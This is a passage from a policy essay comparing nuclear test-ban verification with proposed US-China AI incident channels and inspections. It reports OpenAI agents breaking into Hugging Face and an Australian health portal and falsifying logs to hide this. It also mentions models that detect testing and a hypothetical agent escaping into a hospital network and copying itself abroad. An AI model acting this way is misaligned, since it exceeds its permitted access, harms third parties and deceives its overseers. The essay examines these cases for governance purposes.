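which puts 4.75 at about 19 kilotons. Later research produced different formulas for different rock:

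- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y, so 4.75 means about 10 kilotons
- the main Soviet site, in East Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y, so 4.75 means about 2.5 kilotons

The same limit would therefore have held Soviet tests there to about a quarter the size of American tests in Nevada. The Soviet Union had not yet tested a bomb underground, so its negotiators had no nuclear data of their own to check this against.

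### The treaty of 1963

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made Kennedy and Khrushchev more willing to compromise, but their talks on inspections failed in January 1963. In July Khrushchev dropped his demand that any partial ban come with a halt to underground testing. American, British and Soviet negotiators then agreed on a text in only ten days. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and contained no provisions for verification.

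The parties could leave verification out of the treaty because each side could verify compliance from outside the other's territory. But according to *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, written for the US National Security Council, American stations could detect underground explosions of 10 kilotons or more but couldn't identify them as nuclear. *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* shows that in 1962 the US government still believed a ban on underground tests needed an international control system. Not having to admit inspectors mattered more than perfect detection. The treaty banned tests in outer space even though an American panel had warned that they would be hard to detect.

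The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development. America's military chiefs supported it only if underground testing continued on a large scale. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Richards and Zavales conclude that serious work on inspections was in effect postponed for a generation, apart from a brief attempt in the late 1970s.

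This is the strongest evidence in the nuclear record against premise 5. The partial treaty solved the part of the problem that the public could see, and pressure to solve the rest weakened. By the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard Washington had asked for in 1963, but the governments kept testing. Doubts about seismology had been a real obstacle, but they had also been useful to people who wanted to keep testing for other reasons.

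### Rehearsing for a treaty

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which worked for twenty years. Its members, mostly seismologists, had to design an international system for exchanging seismic data and estimate what it could do. Governments kept the decision on whether such a system would be good enough to verify a ban. This division of work was a deliberate improvement on 1958, when the experts' numbers had become negotiating positions, and it also let states that did not want a ban take part.

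The group ran three large trials. In 1984, 37 countries exchanged basic measurements for two months. Console's *The GSE Story* describes how analysts read the traces by eye each day, noted when the waves arrived and how strong they were, and sent the figures by telex over the weather services' network. This was cheap, but nobody abroad could check whether an analyst had missed something, because each country kept its full recordings.

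The second trial dealt with that weakness by collecting recordings of the waves themselves as well as the measurements. According to the Group of Scientific Experts, 34 countries sent both from 22 April to 9 June 1991. Four experimental data centres, in Australia, Sweden, the Soviet Union and the United States, processed the data and sent back lists of events. Experts then had to reconcile the four sets of results.

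For its third trial, the group changed the design so that a single centre received continuous data from a small set of primary stations and requested recordings from a larger set of auxiliary stations only when it needed to examine an event more closely. Full operation began on 1 January 1995 (Ringdal 1996), when diplomats were already negotiating the treaty. The diplomats adopted the same arrangement, with 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations. The total of 170 is about the same as in the 1958 plan, but the 1996 network needs far fewer instruments for the same job.

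The Group of Scientific Experts provides the clearest support that premise 5 could get, because treaty negotiators took a procedure from its earlier joint work. The technical work also made the dispute over staff much less heated. Russia now runs the monitoring stations on its own soil, which Western experts would not have accepted in 1958. The stations sign their data electronically, and every member can compare the data with recordings from neighbouring countries, so a technician who switched a few wires would be easy to catch.

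The group did not settle when a treaty would come or whether it would allow inspections. Diplomats began formal negotiations on a complete ban only in January 1994, after the Cold War had ended and Russia and the United States had stopped testing, and finished in less than three years.

### Measuring each other's explosions

American and Soviet scientists also worked together on the narrower problem of estimating a test's yield from its seismic magnitude. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, partly because officials suspected the Soviet Union of breaking the limit. The difference in rock between the test sites could make a legal Soviet test look like a violation. By the formula for East Kazakhstan, a 150-kiloton test has a magnitude of about 6.1, but the Nevada formula would give a yield of about 470 kilotons for the same magnitude.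 American analysts knew they had to correct for the rock, but they disagreed about how much.

After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, the American and Soviet governments asked specialists from their weapons laboratories to help. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes the solution, which was for both sides to measure one nuclear explosion at each country's test site. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

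Each side measured the yield from close by. The American method, CORRTEX, uses an electrical cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the faster the cable shortens, the more powerful the explosion. Because both sides then knew the true yield, they could also check how well distant seismic stations had estimated it. In a statement on the day of the second test (Reagan Library, 1988), the White House claimed that the experiment had shown CORRTEX was effective and unintrusive, and that Moscow should now accept its routine use.

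The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, including a right to measure larger tests on site, and the treaty entered into force that December. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, add that the talks changed attitudes towards Soviet compliance and set useful precedents. However, the last Soviet test had taken place in October, so the Americans never got to use their new rights at Semipalatinsk.

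In this case technical work removed an obstacle, but only after a Soviet leader had decided to admit foreigners. The physics behind the crushed-cable measurement was the same as in the 1970s, so new science does not explain the timing. The stakes were also fairly low, since both countries had said they would observe the limit and neither had to give up testing.

### A working network without a treaty in force

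The 1996 treaty bans all nuclear explosions, but it can't take effect until 44 named states have ratified it. Any one of them can therefore block the whole treaty, although the negotiators avoided giving each state a veto over inspections. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), nine of the 44 ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty has 188 signatories and 179 ratifications overall.

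In the meantime, the CTBTO, a preparatory organisation in Vienna, builds and runs the monitoring network. When complete, the network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. It records seismic waves, sound in the oceans, low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. Alaska Native News' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* reports that the network is about 90% complete, and that the CTBTO certified the last American station, in Antarctica, on 5 October 2026. CTBTO head Robert Floyd told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in November 2026 that Russia still operates its 32 facilities and sends their data to Vienna.

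The network's designers aimed to detect explosions equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT anywhere in the world. The network now exceeds that goal, with a detection threshold that the CTBTO puts at about 500 tonnes, or 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. The network detected all six tests that North Korea has declared (Floyd, 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*).

Funding is a weaker point. The budget has "zero nominal growth", so inflation reduces what it can buy, and some members are behind on their payments. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* reports the European Union's concern about both. Still, governments have paid for almost the whole network without knowing whether the treaty will ever take effect, which also supports premise 4. Each station is cheap by military standards, and its data are useful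 for studying earthquakes and warning of tsunamis.

Once the test-ban treaty is in force, a member could ask for a CTBTO inspection, which would go ahead if at least 30 of the 51 states on the Executive Council voted for it. Until then, the organisation can only practise. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) describes its third full-scale exercise, which ran from 10 October to 20 November 2026 with about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment. Russian experts took part in the exercise, in which one team searched about 900 square kilometres of desert for planted evidence while another played the government of the inspected country.

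In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nor, its north-western test site. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports that Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, cited a magnitude 2.75 event recorded at a station in Kazakhstan and claimed that China had used decoupling to hide the explosion. China called the accusation an excuse for the United States to resume testing.

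The CTBTO first announced that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on that day. Eleven days later it added that it had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart and far below 500 tonnes. Swissinfo's *CTBTO confirma que hubo dos detonaciones en 2020 en China* reports Floyd's statement that the data alone could not establish their cause. An inspection might have done so, but neither country has ratified the treaty that would allow one. Access to the same recordings did not end the dispute between the two governments.

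Decoupling has been in dispute for 67 years. On 30 September 2026 the United States, acting alone, blew up conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise a decoupled nuclear test, according to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026). A joint experiment like the one in 1988 would be more convincing to China, but it might also be more useful to a state that wanted to hide a test.

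### Did the technical work bring about the settlement?

Technical work laid the groundwork for the 1996 test ban treaty, but political change determined its timing. The Group of Scientific Experts had a working design for a seismic monitoring network long before 1994, and more seismology would not have persuaded the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing in the 1980s. The preparation still mattered because the political opportunity was brief, and by 1999 the US Senate had rejected the treaty. If negotiators had started in 1994 without a tested design, they might have missed that opportunity.

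One objection to the treaty in 1999 was that nobody could verify compliance. The network has improved since then, but the United States has still not ratified the treaty, so better monitoring alone was not enough. Most states observe a norm against testing, though the treaty is not in force. Fewer than a dozen tests have taken place since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 before. It is hard to know how much the network contributed to that decline. A state that expects to be caught has a reason not to test, but the United States and Russia had also learned a great deal from earlier tests and could maintain their weapons partly with computer simulations.

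That restraint may not last, since both the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing in late 2025. According to WTOP News' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning to US* (2026), Russia said it would test only if the United States did so first. The network would detect any test of a normal size, but it can't prevent one.

### How far the analogy reaches AI

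A nuclear explosion sends out waves that cross borders, but training an AI model does not. A big data centre shows up in satellite images and uses a great deal of electricity, but from outside it looks much the same whether it is training a dangerous model or recommending videos. A nuclear test is itself the forbidden act, whereas running a data centre is normally legal, so finding one proves very little. Most useful checks on AI would need equipment or people inside the building from the beginning. In the first year, governments would therefore face the question of on-site inspection, which nuclear negotiators put off in 1963.

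Some AI activity is visible from abroad. Anyone can test a model that is on sale, and Hugging Face noticed when OpenAI's agents broke in. An AI version of the 1963 treaty could cover what outsiders can observe, such as by setting rules for publicly released models. It would be much easier to agree on than inspections, and it could prevent real harm, just as the 1963 treaty reduced fallout. But companies might then keep their most capable models for internal use, much as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground. Voters would see less to worry about, and a ban on dangerous internal uses could be delayed for decades, as a ban on underground tests was.

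The solution to the staffing problem also doesn't transfer well to AI. Other countries can trust Russia's stations partly because a large explosion in Russia also shakes the ground in Norway and Kazakhstan. If a Chinese official reported how many chips a training run had used, no instrument in Japan could confirm it.

Findings about AI also go out of date faster than findings about seismology. Rock doesn't change, so seismologists can still use what they learned from tests in the 1960s, and a group could work on a monitoring design for twenty years and still have it up to date when diplomats wanted it. When three safety institutes ran their first joint tests in 2024, they already suspected that two of the three tests were too easy. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, a problem seismologists don't have with earthquakes. The magnitude limit of 1960 corresponded to different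 sizes of explosion depending on the rock. A limit on computing power would similarly allow more capable models over time, because developers keep learning to get more from the same chips.

Inspection procedures should go out of date more slowly than tests or limits, because they depend less on this year's models. Negotiators have to decide who may request a visit, how many votes approve it, what inspectors may touch and how they keep evidence safe. Governments could rehearse these procedures, as the CTBTO did in Namibia, before they agree on a treaty. One team could hide a forbidden training run in a small data centre, a second could look for it with agreed tools, and a third could play the host and try to protect its commercial secrets. If the chips were old and the model worthless, American and Chinese experts could run the exercise together without risking much, and they would learn which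 checks work and what information each one reveals.

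## What keeps an arrangement going and what ends it

The United States and China have not agreed on any binding rules for AI, but in September 2026 they promised to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Two governments can open such a channel without settling any question of authority, but keeping it open is harder. American and Chinese officials began a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and never held a second round.

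### One agreement with two names

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, revived the idea of talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and their governments were afterwards reported to be planning a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said at the time that he didn't think there would be such discussions if China were leading the race, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In July, Chinese state media and commentators were saying instead that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026). Each side attributed the talks to its own strength, which probably made them easier to defend at home.

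OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face two months after the May agreement, so the attack can't explain the dialogue, but it does help to explain the channel. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents took part and that they falsified logs to cover their tracks. Australia has since reported that one of OpenAI's agents broke into a government portal for health data. Officials now had examples of AI systems breaking into computers their developer had never meant them to touch. A government that found such an intruder in its own systems could easily mistake it for a deliberate attack by the country where the agent was built.

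Bessent raised the matter with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, during a round of trade talks shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry saying the two sides held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism".

Each government then published its own text. The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists AI seventh of eight items. It creates a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, sets the next exchange for November, and adds a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House fact sheet, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), is nearly identical but calls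 the technology "super intelligence", or SI, and claims that both leaders agreed to the term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" and continued to write "AI".

The two names are a small example of putting off a question by not discussing it. They do no harm at present, but one side could later argue that a "super intelligence" incident must involve only the most advanced systems. A bigger gap is that the White House did not define "incident". Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would tell the other.

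Bessent gave the fullest account of the aims on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to set up a direct line for alerts and to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The exchange on testing would go well beyond a hotline, and it is the riskiest item by the criteria of Bucknall and colleagues, because methods that draw out a model's best performance also help to improve it.

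VOA, citing Reuters, reported in mid-November that the emergency channel was not yet operational and that the two sides had mostly relied on direct contact between senior officials. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had announced who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

### What Shenzhen added

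Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

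The American side announced more only after the trip. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. A day earlier he had promised to block "any form of globalist regulation". The two statements are compatible because a deal between two presidents does not create a global regulator.

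Bessent was more specific that day. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he describes an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new agreement would extend that promise to conventional war. It would be hard to check, and the two sides may disagree about which operations are "major". Bessent spoke in a television interview, so the exact terms will remain uncertain until the governments publish them.

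Two months after the September agreement, the United States and China had made more promises about AI but had not shown that the channel had opened or that an official in one capital could reach the right person in the other.

### An agent in a hospital network

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two governments would probably concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. For example, an American company might be testing an agent's ability to find software flaws when the agent gets out of its test environment and into the network of a hospital in Chengdu.

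1. *Detection.* The hospital's technicians will probably notice first, when they see strange logins or lose access to patient records. They may know only that the traffic comes from rented servers. In July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on the 16th, and OpenAI found only on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. An agent that falsifies logs would delay both discoveries.

2. *Reporting at home.* The hospital tells the Chinese authorities, whose rules since November 2025 have required operators to report serious network incidents within hours. The American company has to tell somebody too. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A state office in Sacramento can't run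 a line to Beijing. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need national systems that require major companies to report.

3. *The threshold.* Triolo expects unauthorised access by an agent to be a likely trigger. By that test, the United States should warn China as soon as it learns that the agent is inside the network. By Chan's test it could wait until the hospital is in trouble. Before the September summit, Stan reports, American officials proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, which one hospital might never do. A low threshold gives earlier warnings but more of them, and staff who receive five trivial alerts a week will start to ignore them. The sensible compromise is a routine message for any break-in and a telephone call once patients are at risk.

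4. *Disclosure.* China needs to know when the agent got in, which addresses it used, how to recognise it and whether the company has stopped it. It doesn't need the model's weights, and Washington won't want to describe the software flaw that the agent exploited, because the same flaw may exist in American hospitals. China has no wish to hand over a map of the hospital's network either. A reservation clause would help here. If the two governments agreed that a warning is not an admission of liability, their lawyers would have less reason to delay it.

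5. *Stopping the agent.* The hospital can disconnect its network and China can block the traffic. If the agent runs on the company's own servers, the company can shut it down. But if the company wants to keep it running for a day to study it, China can't order an American company to do anything. It can only ask Washington, which forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, but did so under export controls that were not designed for escaped agents. If the agent has copied itself to servers in Malaysia, a third government has authority over the machines. If it runs on published weights, there may be no company to call.

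The first four steps need authority within each state, but no settled authority between the two. The fifth works only while everyone wants the agent stopped, because nobody has the recognised right to give the order if they disagree.

An interim rule could fill this gap. For example, it could let the state whose systems are under attack demand a 48-hour shutdown, which the other state could dispute afterwards. The rule would save time in a real emergency, but it would also let either government shut down its rival's best model for two days by alleging an incident. Washington would presumably see the rule as foreign authority over American companies and refuse, and Beijing would have the same reason to refuse.

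### What a warning can prove

A government that had deliberately attacked the hospital might also call it an accident. A warning is still useful evidence of an accident if a state is more likely to send one after an accident than during an attack, when the warning would alert the victim.

Suppose that China initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the break-in was deliberate, and expects a prompt American warning 80% of the time after an accident but only 20% of the time during an attack. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an attack once a warning arrives is

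(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 10%

If no warning arrives, the same calculation gives 63%. The figures change a good deal if the channel is badly staffed and carries a warning after only 30% of accidents. All of these numbers are invented.

| Channel | Chance of an attack after a warning | Chance of an attack after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Warns after 80% of accidents | 10% | 63% |
| Warns after 30% of accidents | 22% | 33% |

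Silence is more alarming on a channel that is supposed to be reliable. If the two governments advertise a reliable line and the American desk is empty one weekend, China may draw a worse conclusion than it would have with no line. The July timetable creates the same danger even if the desk is always staffed, because a government can't warn anyone about an agent that one of its companies hasn't yet noticed is missing. The channel should carry questions as well as alerts. A Chinese official who can ask "Is this yours?" and be told "We don't know yet, we're checking" has less reason to treat silence as a sign of guilt.

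### The science agreement of 1979

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US-China Science and Technology Agreement on 31 January 1979, a month after their countries established diplomatic relations. Ministries and agencies could arrange their own projects under it, and there was no large budget or joint laboratory to dispute. In one project, American and Chinese health researchers followed about 250,000 women in China and showed that folic acid pills greatly reduce serious birth defects of the brain and spine.

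The agreement lasted through the crisis after the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989 and the collision of an American spy plane with a Chinese fighter in 2001. Donald Trump's first administration renewed it in 2018, during a trade war. Scientists on both sides valued the projects, and agencies could drop one that went badly without ending the rest. The agreement came up for renewal about every five years, which let the governments adjust it, as they did in 1991 by adding rules on who owns the results of joint work.

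By 2023 the need for renewal had put the US-China science agreement at risk. Republican members of the US House of Representatives urged the State Department to let it lapse, arguing that China could use the research for military purposes. One of their examples was a joint weather project that launched balloons carrying instruments. American officials also complained that China's data laws kept useful results from reaching the United States. The two governments extended the agreement twice, for six months each time, then let it expire in August 2024.

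The United States and China signed a new version of their science and technology agreement in December 2024 and backdated it to cover the months since the old one lapsed. The State Department said it applied only to basic research and would not support the development of critical and emerging technologies, which the United States considers to include AI. The new version also strengthens the terms on researchers' safety and equal sharing of data. Narrowing the agreement probably saved it, but the two countries' oldest framework for joint science now offers little support for joint research on AI safety, which needs its own arrangement.

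### Six conditions, and cases against them

These cases suggest six conditions that help an arrangement to last. None is a law, and there are cases that count against each.

*Both sides benefit, and neither gains much more than the other.* The science agreement did not meet this condition. China was far behind in 1979 and had more to learn, yet the United States renewed the agreement for decades, partly because it wanted China on its side against the Soviet Union. In Grieco's terms, k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, was low. Complaints grew when China became a rival, so this condition matters mainly between rivals, and an arrangement can start to fail it when the relationship changes, even if its terms stay the same.

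*Agreed limits on disclosure may matter more than how much sensitive information the parties disclose.* Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors kept watch outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Few sites were more sensitive, but the arrangement worked because it was reciprocal and because the negotiators had written down what inspectors could see.

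Each government needs the authority at home to keep its promises, but that authority is not enough to keep an arrangement going. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed not to steal trade secrets through hacking and planned a hotline for cybercrime cases. China's government surely had the power to restrain its own hackers. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

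*Named technical staff run the arrangement.* Operators can keep a hotline working, but they can't make leaders use it. The line that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 had operators on duty day and night who sent each other test messages every hour, and the two leaders used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. The United States and China have had a line between their defence ministries since 2008, but when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023 and asked for a call, the Chinese defence minister declined.

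*Leaving is easy.* This is the weakest of the six conditions, because it helps an arrangement to start more than it helps it to last. A government takes less of a risk by joining something it can easily leave. But the space station's partners have stayed together largely because leaving would wreck the station. In August 2022 China suspended talks on climate and drugs and cancelled several military meetings because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, had visited Taiwan. Stopping those talks was a convenient way to protest because China lost so little by it.

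*The parties have set a date for returning to the open question.* Intelsat's smaller members accepted American control partly because a date was set for revisiting it. But the Antarctic Treaty has no expiry date and has outlasted most agreements that have one, and the science agreement nearly ended because its term ran out. The safest design probably requires the parties to meet on a set date to review the arrangement, but lets it continue if they fail to agree.

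Measured against these conditions, the AI channel looks easy to start and easy to lose.

| Condition | Science agreement | AI incident channel, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No large relative gains | Doubtful by 2023, better after the narrowing | Met for warnings, doubtful for testing methods |
| Limits on disclosure | Tighter since 2024 | None announced |
| Authority at home | Agencies run their own projects | Incomplete, at least in the United States |
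| Named staff | Yes, in the agencies | None announced |
| Cheap to leave | Yes | Yes |
| Date for review | Every five years | None announced beyond the November exchange |

Triolo told VOA that the channel could stay useful in tense periods but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Technical staff could work on this now, for instance by agreeing on a one-page form for alerts and practising with invented incidents.

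The channel is most likely to end because of a dispute over something else. It grew out of trade talks, so it has influential sponsors in both governments but is tied to their disputes. After Washington announced its rule on remote access to chips in November, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The trade truce is due to expire by 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). If the truce collapses, either side could suspend the AI talks in protest, as China suspended the climate talks in 2022.

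The channel also depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", but he has two years left in office. Moving the alert line to permanent technical offices, away from the trade negotiators, would protect it from both dangers, but it might lose the attention of the people who can start it.

### How much further the two could go

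Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the U.S.-China relationship allows. According to VOA, he reasons that any cooperation is hard because the United States is ahead in AI but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. He still sees value in a dialogue that helps each government understand the risks and builds some confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University similarly calls a conversation about risk "the low-hanging fruit".

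The case for cooperating on more than a hotline is that a hotline's warning can come too late. In the hospital example, it comes after the agent has broken in. Common standards for testing and containing agents might have kept the agent out. Xi seems to want wider cooperation, at least in public. In September he said that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. After the May summit, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising". Grieco's theory would predict China's enthusiasm, since China would gain more from an open exchange as long as it is behind.

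If Bessent's account is right, the promise about military decisions already goes beyond the September results. This counts only slightly against McGuire's view, because the promise requires no disclosure and there is no known way to verify it, so either side gives up very little by making it. A better test would be whether the two sides exchange methods for testing models, as Bessent said he expected. McGuire was too pessimistic if American and Chinese testers compare how they check whether an agent can escape, but probably right if they exchange only general principles.

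Krasodomski's plan for global guardrails, which Chatham House published in December 2026, is more ambitious. Britain would pursue it through the G20. The September agreement makes the plan a little more plausible, since both powers it depends on have now accepted that AI incidents can be a shared problem. But Trump's guardrails are for "the two of us", and neither government has offered to let others help write them.

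Britain could start smaller by asking Washington and Beijing to extend their warnings to any country that an agent reaches. Australia has an obvious interest in this, because warnings shared only between those two governments would not have alerted it to the OpenAI agent inside its health data portal.
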